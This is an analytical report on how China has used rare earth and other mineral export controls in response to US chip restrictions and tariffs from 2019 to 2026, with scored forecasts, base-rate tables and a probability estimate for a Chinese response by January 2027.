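Magnet exports recovered within months. By July and August they were above their earlier level, and by Wachtmeister's calculation they averaged 25% more after the recovery than before the controls. Exports of the raw metals did worse, with dysprosium oxide averaging 29% less than before the controls and yttrium oxide 50% less, even excluding the first three months. Shipments of both oxides to Germany, the Netherlands and the United States had not resumed by October 2025, although the United States had bought very little dysprosium oxide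 directly before the controls.

Magnet exports recovered after China and the United States agreed on tariffs in May and on faster licences in June. New mines and substitutes could not have eased the shortage so quickly. Buyers could get magnets again because Chinese officials approved the exports, which supports the view that China had real leverage.

The effect on prices outside China lasted at least until the end of June 2026. Dysprosium delivered to North America cost about 4.4 times as much as in China across 2025, according to an analyst quoted in S&P Global's *China's tougher rare earths rules put pressure on supply* (2026). In April 2026 it cost $2,000 a kilogram, ten times the Chinese price, and at the end of June it cost $2,100. If RAND had asked again, this time for 2026, whether dysprosium would reach $1,000, the answer would have been "yes" based on the American price but "no"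 based on the Chinese one.

Only some of the metals were in short supply. In the first half of 2026, officials approved exports of light rare earths in about 30 days on average and volumes grew, while heavy rare earths remained scarce, according to SMM's *China Rare Earth Export Review* (2026). SMM's *China's Dysprosium Exports Surge 553.55% YoY, Setting New Record High* reports record exports of dysprosium, a heavy rare earth, in January 2026, yet American buyers were still paying ten times the Chinese price three months later. The record may reflect a batch of approvals or sales to a few favoured countries.

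China also avoided most of the harm to its own exporters that Mining Journal had predicted. It never imposed a complete ban, and it soon allowed exports of magnets, the more valuable product, to resume. *China tightens export controls on rare earths*, by the law firm CMS, reports that Chinese customs has brought more cases and imposed heavier penalties since early 2025, so smuggling may help buyers less than it did after 2010.

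### The rules of October 2025

On 9 October 2025 China extended its controls to goods made in other countries. MOFCOM's *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* (2025), issued by the commerce ministry, required a Chinese licence in three situations:

- A foreign company exports a magnet, a part containing one, or a sputtering target, and Chinese rare earths make up at least 0.1% of its value. (A sputtering target is a block of metal from which a machine deposits thin films on a chip.)
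- A foreign company exports listed rare earth products that it made with Chinese rare earths and with Chinese mining, refining or magnet technology.
- A foreign company re-exports listed items that were made in China.

Under the first of these controls, a German company selling a $1,000 motor part to an American customer would have needed Beijing's permission if the part contained $1 worth of Chinese dysprosium. The seller would also have had to give the buyer a declaration passing on the same duties, so the controls would have continued to apply as the metal moved from company to company.

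The ministry would in principle refuse licences for exports to foreign military users, companies on its control lists, and subsidiaries at least 50% owned by those companies. It would decide case by case on exports for making or developing logic chips at 14 nm or below, memory chips with 256 or more layers, and the equipment and materials for such chips, and on exports for AI research with potential military uses. Nearly every advanced chip factory is outside China, so the clause on chips gave Beijing possible leverage over TSMC, Samsung and their suppliers.

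Other notices the same day added five more rare earths, processing equipment, lithium-ion batteries and some industrial diamonds. The licence requirement for re-exported Chinese goods applied immediately. China suspended the rules a month later, before the requirement for foreign-made goods was due to start on 1 December, so nobody knows whether China could have enforced that requirement. Rhodium Group's *Critical Mineral Chokepoints Extend Far Beyond Mining and Refining* reports that the ministry lacked qualified staff abroad to check how buyers used the goods, but was working on the problem.

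### What the United States gave up

Trump responded on 10 October by threatening an additional 100% tariff. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States had "plenty of straight brute-force countermeasures", including limits on chip design software and aircraft parts, according to Fortune (2025). Bloomberg's *Bessent Floats Longer-Term China Truce After Rare Earths Gambit* (2025) reports that two days later he suggested a longer pause in tariffs if China dropped its plan. Trump and Xi agreed on a one-year truce on 30 October.

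| Date | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Cuts its "reciprocal" tariff to 10% for 90 days | Cuts its tariff to match; promises to withdraw other measures taken since 2 April |
| June and July 2025 | Lifts a ban on selling chip design software, imposed in late May | Promises faster rare earth licences |
| October and November 2025 | Cuts tariffs; suspends port fees and the affiliates rule | Suspends the October rules and the ban on gallium, germanium and antimony |

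Wachtmeister concludes that the mineral controls played a significant role in these outcomes. The size of that role is hard to judge, because the tariffs were also hurting American importers and the government might have reduced the tariffs anyway. The clearest evidence that the controls mattered is the exchange of June and July, in which the United States lifted the software ban within a week of the agreement on licences.

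Rare earths helped China reverse American restrictions from 2025, but there is little sign that they helped it remove older ones. Every American concession in the table undid a 2025 measure. The chip controls of 2022 to 2024 stayed in place, including those on high-bandwidth memory, which Chinese negotiators had asked the United States to relax. Trump did loosen an older limit in December when he cleared Nvidia's H200 for export, but Beijing was reluctant to let the chips in, which suggests that it had not bargained hard for them.

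China conceded less than it seemed to, because it gave up rules that were three weeks old but kept the April licences, which Mining Technology found still in force in April 2026. That supports CSIS's *China's New Rare Earth and Magnet Restrictions Threaten U.S. Defense Supply Chains*, which judged soon after the October rules came out that they were probably a negotiating tactic. Fortune reported just before the truce that China seemed to have gone too far and might drive other countries towards Washington. Other countries moved somewhat in that direction in June 2026, when the Group of Seven (G7) countries agreed to limit their imports of rare earths and magnets from any single outside supplier to less than 60% by 2030.

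### Chips or tariffs?

Anyone who predicted a response to chip restrictions scores differently depending on whether these events count as one. Wachtmeister attributes the mineral controls of 2023 and 2024 mainly to American chip restrictions, and those of 2025 mainly to the tariff war. Hendrix (2025), of the Peterson Institute for International Economics, had reached a similar view by May, before the October rules.

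There is strong evidence that China imposed the controls of February and April 2025 in response to American tariffs. Each set of controls came within two days of a new American tariff, and China announced its own tariffs at the same time. The Biden administration's chip restrictions of mid-January, including the AI Diffusion Rule, may have contributed to the February controls. But China announced those controls about three weeks later, on the day the American tariff took effect.

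The October controls were different because they came while tariffs were on hold under a truce that ran until November, and nine days after BIS published its affiliates rule. China's text also resembled American chip controls in several ways. It treated companies at least 50% owned by listed companies as if they were listed too, which the law firm Mayer Brown (2025) said "mirrors" the American rule. Crowell & Moring, another law firm, saw Chinese versions of the Foreign Direct Product Rule and of the American rule on foreign goods with a small share of controlled content. Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, called the chip thresholds almost identical to those of BIS. That is fair for logic chips, but the American limit for flash memory in 2022 was 128 layers, half the Chinese figure.

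Wachtmeister's account of the weeks before 9 October mentions American port fees and tariffs on vehicles and wood but omits the affiliates rule. That rule weakens his claim that the 2025 controls were mainly part of the tariff war, at least for the October controls.

The affiliates rule probably explains only part of China's decision in October. Nine days is very little time to write several interlocking notices with product lists and model declarations, so officials had probably drafted most of them earlier. Xi and Trump were also due to meet at the end of the month, and the controls on the five additional rare earths were to start on 8 November, just after the meeting. Most plausibly, China had the controls ready as a bargaining tool, and the affiliates rule prompted it to use them then. A forecaster who predicted in 2024 that China would answer a new chip control with rare earth controls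 deserves credit for the October controls but not the April ones.

Since then China has used minerals in disputes that have little to do with chips or tariffs. In February 2026 it barred exports of goods with possible military uses to 20 Japanese firms, after Japan's prime minister commented on Taiwan. On 22 June, according to S&P Global, it did the same to ten American companies, including MP Materials, which runs the only active rare earth mine in the United States. The G7 had announced its import target five days earlier. In July China extended the restrictions to European companies, including the German arms maker Rheinmetall.

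### Scores, including a play-money market

| Date | Forecaster | Forecast | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | CSIS report | Exports pause, and some American firms run short | Right |
| April 2025 | Speaker at a CSIS briefing | Both sides come to the table in the summer, after enough pain | Partly right: they agreed on a first truce in May |
| April 2025 | Mining Journal | A complete ban would break China's hold on the market | Uncheckable: no complete ban |
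| April 2025 | Matthews | The controls put America's long-term strategic goals at risk | Uncheckable |
| May 2025 | HumanProgress | Markets can quickly undermine China's leverage | Wrong so far for heavy rare earths |
| October 2025 | CSIS | The October rules are probably a negotiating tactic | Right |
| January 2026 | Analyst quoted by S&P Global | High prices outside China persist in the short term | Right |
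| March 2026 | Manifold traders | 30% chance of renewed gallium restrictions by the end of 2026 | Unresolved, probably no |

The briefing forecast comes from CSIS's *Analyzing the Escalating U.S.-China Trade Conflict and Rare Earth Export Restrictions*. The speaker also thought the two governments could reach a deal that let both claim victory, which fits the October truce well. The verdict on HumanProgress is somewhat harsh, because the article drew a lesson from 2010 and set no date. But it presented that lesson as a reason not to worry, and buyers were still paying very high prices more than a year later.

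Manifold is a website where people bet on future events. In its market *Will China reinstate or enforce export restrictions on gallium*, traders bet on whether China would restrict gallium exports to the United States again before the end of 2026. The market resolves as "no" if China explicitly extends its suspension of the ban, which China did on 24 November. China could still reverse itself in December. If it doesn't, the 30% forecast will have a Brier score of 0.18 (2 × 0.3²), compared with 0.50 for even odds. That would be a respectable result, though the market was small and its traders used play money.

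Under the market's wording, a restriction counts only if it goes beyond the situation before 2024, when direct gallium shipments to the United States had already stopped. The market could therefore resolve to "no" even if American buyers were still getting no gallium from China.

### How long the leverage might last

Since April 2025, the United States has been trying to make the sceptics' predictions come true. CSIS's *Rare Earth Export Restrictions One Year Later* lists billions of dollars in government financing, guaranteed purchases and a minimum price of $110 a kilogram for neodymium-praseodymium. This is a mixture of two light rare earths, so the minimum price does not directly help with the heavy ones, which are scarcest. S&P Global's analysts expected no notable new supply of heavy rare earths until 2027.

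ChinaTalk expects China's leverage to fade as other countries build their own supply, and sees this as a reason for Beijing to use that leverage soon. Rhodium Group is less sure it will fade. China also dominates products made from the minerals, such as magnets and silicon wafers, and high minimum prices for metals would raise costs for the foreign manufacturers that compete with it. When Japan tried to reduce its dependence on Chinese rare earths, some of its magnet makers apparently moved to countries where they could keep using them.

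### The extensions to January 2027

In November 2026 both governments extended the truce by about two months, keeping China's October rules and the American affiliates rule suspended until 10 January 2027. China also kept a 24% tariff on American goods suspended until then but continued to charge another 10%, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of 24 pct additional tariff on U.S. goods* (2026).

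China has extended its suspension of the ban on gallium, germanium and antimony until 27 January. *China makes fresh move on critical minerals in US trade war* (The News International, 2026) reports that the announcement came a week after Xi and Trump met for the third time that year. It also came eight days after the American rule on remote access to AI chips. In December 2024 China had answered a chip control with a mineral ban within a day. This time it threatened countermeasures but extended the suspension, perhaps because it had more to lose from ending the truce. But the threat of mineral controls had not deterred American officials from issuing the chip rule during the truce.

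Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, a Washington think tank, confirmed that exporters still need licences, according to Alaska Native News' *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). On 25 November, the day after the extension, the United States proposed a new 20% tariff on Chinese goods. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. additional tariffs on China, other economies* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry responded by reserving the right to take "necessary measures". If the truce lapses on 10 January, the October rules could return at once, 17 days before the suspension of the gallium ban ends.

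## Why predictions missed and how to forecast responses to AI policy

Some forecasters overrated China's chip industry, others underrated it, and several expected China to tolerate restrictions that it later responded to. They had no single bias, but a few mistakes recur, and some of them are avoidable.

### Recurring mistakes

Some forecasters expected mass production to follow soon after a prototype. In November 2024, RAND's crowd gave a 37% chance that a Chinese organisation would make fast immersion lithography machines before 2026, although no Chinese company had sold even a slow one. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* repeats reports that Huawei was testing an EUV prototype and aimed to make 5 nm chips by 2026 and large volumes by 2027. As of August 2026, China's known EUV prototype had made no chips.

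Other forecasts ignored stockpiles. Jeffrey Kessler of BIS told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips in 2025, but IDC later counted about four times that number. Huawei was able to exceed Kessler's estimate because it could use millions of dies it had stockpiled from TSMC.

Many observers thought China's delay in retaliating meant that it could not or would not retaliate. In February 2023, Craig Allen of the US-China Business Council said China had no reason to retaliate. Five months later, China announced its first export licence requirements for gallium and germanium.

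Americans on both sides of the debate over chip sales treated China's government and its companies as one buyer. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies expected Beijing to "pocket" any relaxation of the controls. Chinese companies ordered more than two million H200s, but their government kept most of the delivered chips in Hong Kong.

Finally, forecasters treated American policy as settled. In December 2023, the trade association SEMI expected Chinese equipment purchases to dip after a year of heavy buying. But Chinese chipmakers expected new American controls every year, so they kept buying early.

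CSIS blames the missed predictions on a more general habit of casting China as "a static and predictable foil" to a dynamic United States. Its main example is SMIC's 7 nm chips of 2022, which it describes as well beyond what experts had thought possible. The example is weaker than it looks because Khan and Flynn had allowed for 7 nm without EUV two years earlier.

### What research on experts and adversaries explains

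Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) is the best-known test of expert forecasts. He collected tens of thousands of probability estimates from 284 people who advised or commented on politics and economics for a living. On average, their estimates were little more accurate than giving every outcome equal odds, and less accurate than simple rules such as extending the recent trend.

The chip record partly fits this pattern. Assuming no change would have beaten several of SEMI's forecasts, and extending a ten-year trend would have slightly beaten IC Insights on Chinese chip production. A projection from past data also beat Foretell's crowd on US–China trade in 2021. Page and colleagues report that in 2020 the crowd expected trade of $505 billion for 2021, $142 billion below the projection. US census figures later put the total at about $656 billion, close to the projection. For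 2020, the crowd and the projection each missed by more than $60 billion.

But a rule that extrapolates from the past fails when behaviour changes. In early 2023, it would have forecast no Chinese mineral controls. Tetlock also found that "foxes", who draw on many ideas, forecast better than "hedgehogs", who rely on one big idea. Gregory Allen's May 2023 forecast is an exception. He explained Chinese policy largely by one event, the 2018 ZTE ban, and correctly predicted further retaliation.

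In *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999), CIA veteran Richards Heuer described another mistake, which he called mirror-imaging. Analysts who lack information about a foreign government tend to assume it will do what their own would do in its place. One of his examples is India's 1998 nuclear tests, which surprised American intelligence even though the governing party had campaigned on a promise to acquire nuclear weapons. American analysts who thought China would not restrict its minerals trade, in order to protect foreign investment, may have made the same mistake by assuming that China valued the investment as much as they would have.

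Heuer also warned that people see central direction in foreign governments where there is little. His warning fits the way forecasters confused Beijing with Chinese companies, though the companies did obey when officials stepped in.

In October 2025, however, mirror-imaging would have worked. China's rare earth rules copied the American 50% test for affiliates and the American claim to control goods made abroad. A forecaster who had asked what BIS would do if it controlled the world's rare earths would have come close to predicting these rules.

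Research on sanctions adds a reason to expect little compromise. Daniel Drezner argues in *The Sanctions Paradox* (1999) that governments are most willing to sanction adversaries, who concede least because they expect more conflict and fear that conceding now will weaken them later. China's drive for self-sufficiency fits this argument well. But the theory mainly explains concessions and is little help in predicting when a target will retaliate.

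In *The Target Strikes Back* (2018), a study of Russia's 2014 ban on Western food imports, Masha Hedberg argues that Russia retaliated selectively, weighing the harm to the other side against the cost at home. China's early choice of gallium and germanium looks similar, since they earn it little export revenue but matter a great deal to a few foreign buyers. Its refusal of American AI chips fits less well, because that badly hurt Chinese AI companies. Cost also can't explain why China waited until 2023 to restrict gallium, since gallium exports were no more valuable to it in 2019.

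### How often mineral controls followed American chip controls

On 17 November 2026 China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures against the new American rule on renting AI chips abroad. A forecaster who wants to know whether China will restrict mineral exports in response can start from the base rate, meaning how often it did so after earlier American controls. That requires a counting rule, written before counting:

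- An American control counts if it newly restricts Chinese access to chips, chipmaking equipment or chip design software, and applies to China as a whole, to Huawei or SMIC, or to the affiliates of all listed companies.
- A Chinese response counts if, within 60 days, the government announces a new licence requirement or ban on exporting a mineral, metal or magnet.
- Threats, slower licensing and penalties for individual companies do not count.
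- China's motive doesn't matter, because outsiders can seldom establish it.

| American control | What it restricted | Chinese mineral measure within 60 days |
|---|---|---|
| May 2019 | Sales to Huawei | None |
| May 2020 | Foreign-made chips for Huawei | None |
| August 2020 | The same, more strictly | None |
| December 2020 | Sales to SMIC | None |
| October 2022 | AI chips and equipment for all of China | None |
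| October 2023 | The same, more strictly | Graphite licences, after 3 days |
| December 2024 | High-bandwidth memory and more equipment | Ban on gallium, germanium and antimony, after 1 day |
| January 2025 | AI chips worldwide | Licences for tungsten and four other metals, after about 3 weeks |
| April 2025 | Nvidia's H20 | None |
| May 2025 | Chip design software | None |
| September 2025 | Affiliates of listed companies | Broad rare earth controls, after 10 days |
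| May 2026 | Chips for Chinese subsidiaries abroad | None |

China responded to none of the five controls from 2019 to 2022 and to four of the seven since, a rate of 57% for the later period and 33% overall. The 57% rate is the better guide because China's export control law dates from October 2020 and China first used minerals against chip controls in July 2023. The table omits that first use, the licensing requirement for gallium and germanium, because it followed a Dutch rule and came almost nine months after the previous American one.

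Two of the verdicts are debatable. China almost certainly introduced the metal licences of February 2025 in response to tariffs, and excluding them lowers the recent rate to three in seven.

The other doubtful case is June 2026. The ministry answered the May measure on Chinese subsidiaries with a protest, according to Global Times' *China urges US to correct erroneous practices* (2026). Less than three weeks later, it cut off exports of Chinese goods with possible military uses to ten American companies, two of them in the rare earth business, according to Global Times' *China adds 10 US entities to export control list* (2026). Shanghai Metals Market's *China Hits Back* traces the move to a Pentagon blacklist of 8 June and expects a negligible effect on China's magnet exports. Two days after the listing, the ministry also set up a system that rewards informants for reporting illegal mineral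 exports, according to Global Times' *China improves reporting system for strategic mineral export control violations* (2026). The system enforces existing controls without adding new ones. Counting either step would raise the rate to five in seven.

A high rate also doesn't prove that chip controls provoke mineral controls, because China has restricted minerals for other reasons too. It announced seven mineral restrictions between January 2023 and mid-November 2026, so a 60-day period starting on a random day in that span had about a 30% chance of containing one. Among seven such periods picked at random, four or more would contain a restriction about one time in eight. The link is therefore plausible, but the high rate could be partly luck. The speed of China's responses in October 2023 and December 2024 is stronger evidence of a link than the number of responses.

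### A forecast for January 2027

The 60 days after 16 November 2026 end on 15 January 2027. Two facts lower the odds below 57%.

The United States and China have a trade truce. Three of the seven recent controls also came during a truce (May 2025, September 2025 and May 2026), and China responded with a mineral measure only to the September one. That gives a starting probability of one in three that China would respond to a new control during the current truce with a mineral measure.

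China has also let time pass. By 5 December, 19 days after the rule, it had announced no new mineral control, and three of its four earlier responses came within ten days. If it were going to respond, there would have been only about a one in four chance of its waiting this long. The updated probability is

(1/3 × 1/4) ÷ (1/3 × 1/4 + 2/3) = 1/9, or about 11%

Starting from 57% instead of one in three would give 25%. The result therefore depends a good deal on the truce, and the evidence on truces comes from only three cases.

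More recent news includes both a Chinese threat of countermeasures and signs of restraint. A week after the threat, China extended the pause in its ban on gallium, germanium and antimony. Zhou Mi, a researcher at a Chinese trade academy, told Global Times that this showed "continued goodwill and flexibility". *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the threat depended on the United States persisting, and that the ministry asked for talks in the same statement. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the two leaders met on 19 November and expected to meet again at the Group of 20 summit in Miami in December. A new mineral control before that meeting would put the talks at risk.

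But the truce runs out on 10 January, five days before the window closes. A plan for $60 billion of mutual tariff cuts was still unfinished in November, according to AsiaOne's *China extends US trade truce by 2 months* (2026). The United States has since proposed a new 20% tariff, and White House adviser Kevin Hassett has said that chip controls will tighten if officials confirm that the most advanced chips have reached China (Tao, *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives*, 2026). Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) also see the chip rule and the unfinished tariff deal as threats to the truce.

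These considerations roughly cancel out, so a reasonable forecast is 10%. Its Brier score will be 0.02 if China announces nothing and 1.62 if it announces a control.

The question needs resolution criteria that leave little to argue about later:

- **Question:** Will China announce a new mineral export control from 16 November 2026 to 15 January 2027, Beijing time?
- **Yes:** The commerce ministry publishes a new licence requirement or ban covering at least one mineral, metal or magnet, for the United States or for all countries. The announcement is enough, even if the measure takes effect later.
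- **No:** Anything else, including threats, penalties for named companies, stricter enforcement and longer waits for licences.
- **Expired suspensions:** If an existing control returns only because its suspension runs out, the answer is still no.
- **Motive:** A control that the ministry presents as a reply to tariffs counts.

The question needs a stated start date because the sources give different ones. The Bureau of Industry and Security dated its announcement 15 November, while Morrison Foerster gives 16 November for the filing and 19 November for publication. Counting from publication would keep the question open until 18 January, eight days after the truce ends.

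The rule on expired suspensions matters most. If the truce lapses, the rare earth rules of October 2025 could return without a new decision, and they would hurt buyers as much as newly announced controls. But every response in the table was a new announcement, so the base rate does not cover a lapse, which needs a separate forecasting question.

Trade volumes need a separate forecasting question, because shipments can fall without a newly announced restriction. Chinese shipments of rare earths and related products to the United States were 49% lower in June 2026 than a year earlier, while those to the Netherlands more than doubled, according to China Daily's *Rules-based critical mineral export oversight enhanced* (2026). China had announced no new rare earth licence requirement that spring, so a question about volumes could have resolved "yes" that month while one about announcements resolved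 "no".

### China's draft controls on AI technology

The same method works for a question with a longer deadline. On 16 October 2026 China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), a Chinese company would need permission to install a restricted model on computers abroad, but not to let foreigners use it through a website or app. The draft exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers. The ministry said most AI technology would stay freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse.

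ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that, until a final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the technologies on the draft list in advance.

The closest precedents for forecasting whether the ministry will issue a final list by 16 October 2027 are two revisions of its catalogue of technologies whose export it bans or restricts. The first took almost a year to go from draft to final version, from 30 December 2022 to 21 December 2023. The second took about six and a half months, from 2 January to 15 July 2025.

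Both drafts therefore became final within a year, but two cases can't justify a forecast of 100%. A common correction, Laplace's rule of succession, adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the count:

(2 + 1) ÷ (2 + 2) = 75%

The registration requirement suggests that the ministry is serious, but it also gives officials some control in the meantime, so they have less reason to hurry. AI changes faster than the battery and metal-processing technologies in the earlier drafts, so a second round of consultation may be needed. China could also hold the list back to use as leverage in talks with Washington. None of these considerations clearly outweighs the others, so the estimate can stay at 75%.

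The answer would be "yes" only if the ministry published a final list that restricts at least one of the 23 technologies. A second draft or an extension of the registration requirement would not count. A narrower list would count, so there should be a separate question on whether it still covers the overseas installation of models, the part that matters most to foreign users.

The mistakes in the chip forecasts could recur here. If the ministry issues the list in early 2027, observers may call it retaliation for the American rule of November 2026, although the draft came out a month before that rule. If the ministry hasn't issued the list by summer, they may conclude that Beijing has given up, even though one of the two earlier drafts took almost a year to become final. And a strict list would not mean that Chinese AI companies want to sell only in China, since many have reason to seek customers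 abroad.

### What policymakers can do with the odds

Forecasts are most useful before a decision. An official considering a new chip control can ask forecasters how likely China is to impose mineral controls if the United States issues the rule, and how likely if it does not. The difference is the risk the rule adds. If the probabilities are 10% with the rule and 8% without it, the rule adds only two percentage points of risk, which is a weak argument against it.

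Once the government has issued the rule, policymakers can use the odds to decide which preparations are worthwhile. Suppose a reserve of gallium would cost $50 million and prevent $1 billion of losses if China cut off supplies. The reserve is worth buying if the chance of a cutoff is above 5%. Two advisers who put that chance at 10% and 25% can therefore agree to buy it without settling their disagreement.

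Page and colleagues argue that two policymakers may disagree about where US–China relations are heading but agree on what to do if they worsen, so they can settle in advance which events should trigger a review. Page and colleagues also take up Tetlock's proposal to ask a cluster of short questions that can be scored separately and together help answer a larger question. For the November 2026 rule, the questions could be whether the rare earth rules of October 2025 will be back in force by the end of January, whether shipments to the United States will fall by half, and whether China will take any formal measure that names the American rule.

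The last of these questions should have higher odds than 10%, because during the truce China has mostly retaliated without new mineral controls. In August 2026 it tightened exports of drones and their parts to the United States, added six American organisations to a countermeasure list and opened a security review of imported printers and copiers. China Daily's *Measures unveiled to counter US curbs* (2026) reports that the commerce ministry called these steps "overall restrained" and presented them as a response to American restrictions on Chinese telecommunications and other equipment. The headline of Kok (2026), *China moves against US rare earth, defence firms in 'calibrated' response*, describes the June listing in similar terms. An official who watched only for mineral controls would have missed both the August measures and the June listing.

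### Whether seven cases are enough

A sceptic can object that seven cases are too few to give a meaningful rate, since reclassifying one moves it by 14 percentage points. The two governments also learn from each round and change how they behave, so past cases may be a poor guide to what they will do next.

A test on past data supports the objection. Suppose that before each of the seven controls since 2023, a forecaster had estimated the chance of a response from the response rate up to that point, corrected with Laplace's rule. Using all cases since 2019, she would have given only a 14% chance of a response in October 2023, and her average Brier score over the seven controls would have been 0.75. Counting only cases from 2023 onward would have improved her score to 0.59. Both scores are worse than the 0.50 she would have received by predicting 50% every time.

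The base rate alone was therefore a poor guide. The rate counted from 2019 was too low when China was starting to use mineral controls, and the updated rate was too high once truces began. In both periods, the forecaster had reasons to depart from the rate. China had passed a countermeasures law in 2020 and used its mineral controls in July 2023, three months before the graphite licences. The May 2025 truce was public before the United States restricted chip design software later that month.

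Forecasters who don't count past cases rely on the same small sample without showing how they use it. The analyst who in December 2022 called rare earth retaliation "extremely unlikely" was also relying on a short history, but nobody could see which cases he had in mind or how much one more would change his view. With an explicit count, a critic can replace the 60 days with 90, drop the doubtful case of February 2025, and see whether the answer changes.

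The sample limits how precise the answer can be. For the rule of November 2026, any probability from 5% to 25% is defensible, and nobody could show from this record that 10% is a better estimate than 12%. But the range rules out both the view that China will almost certainly cut off minerals and the view that it has no reason to.
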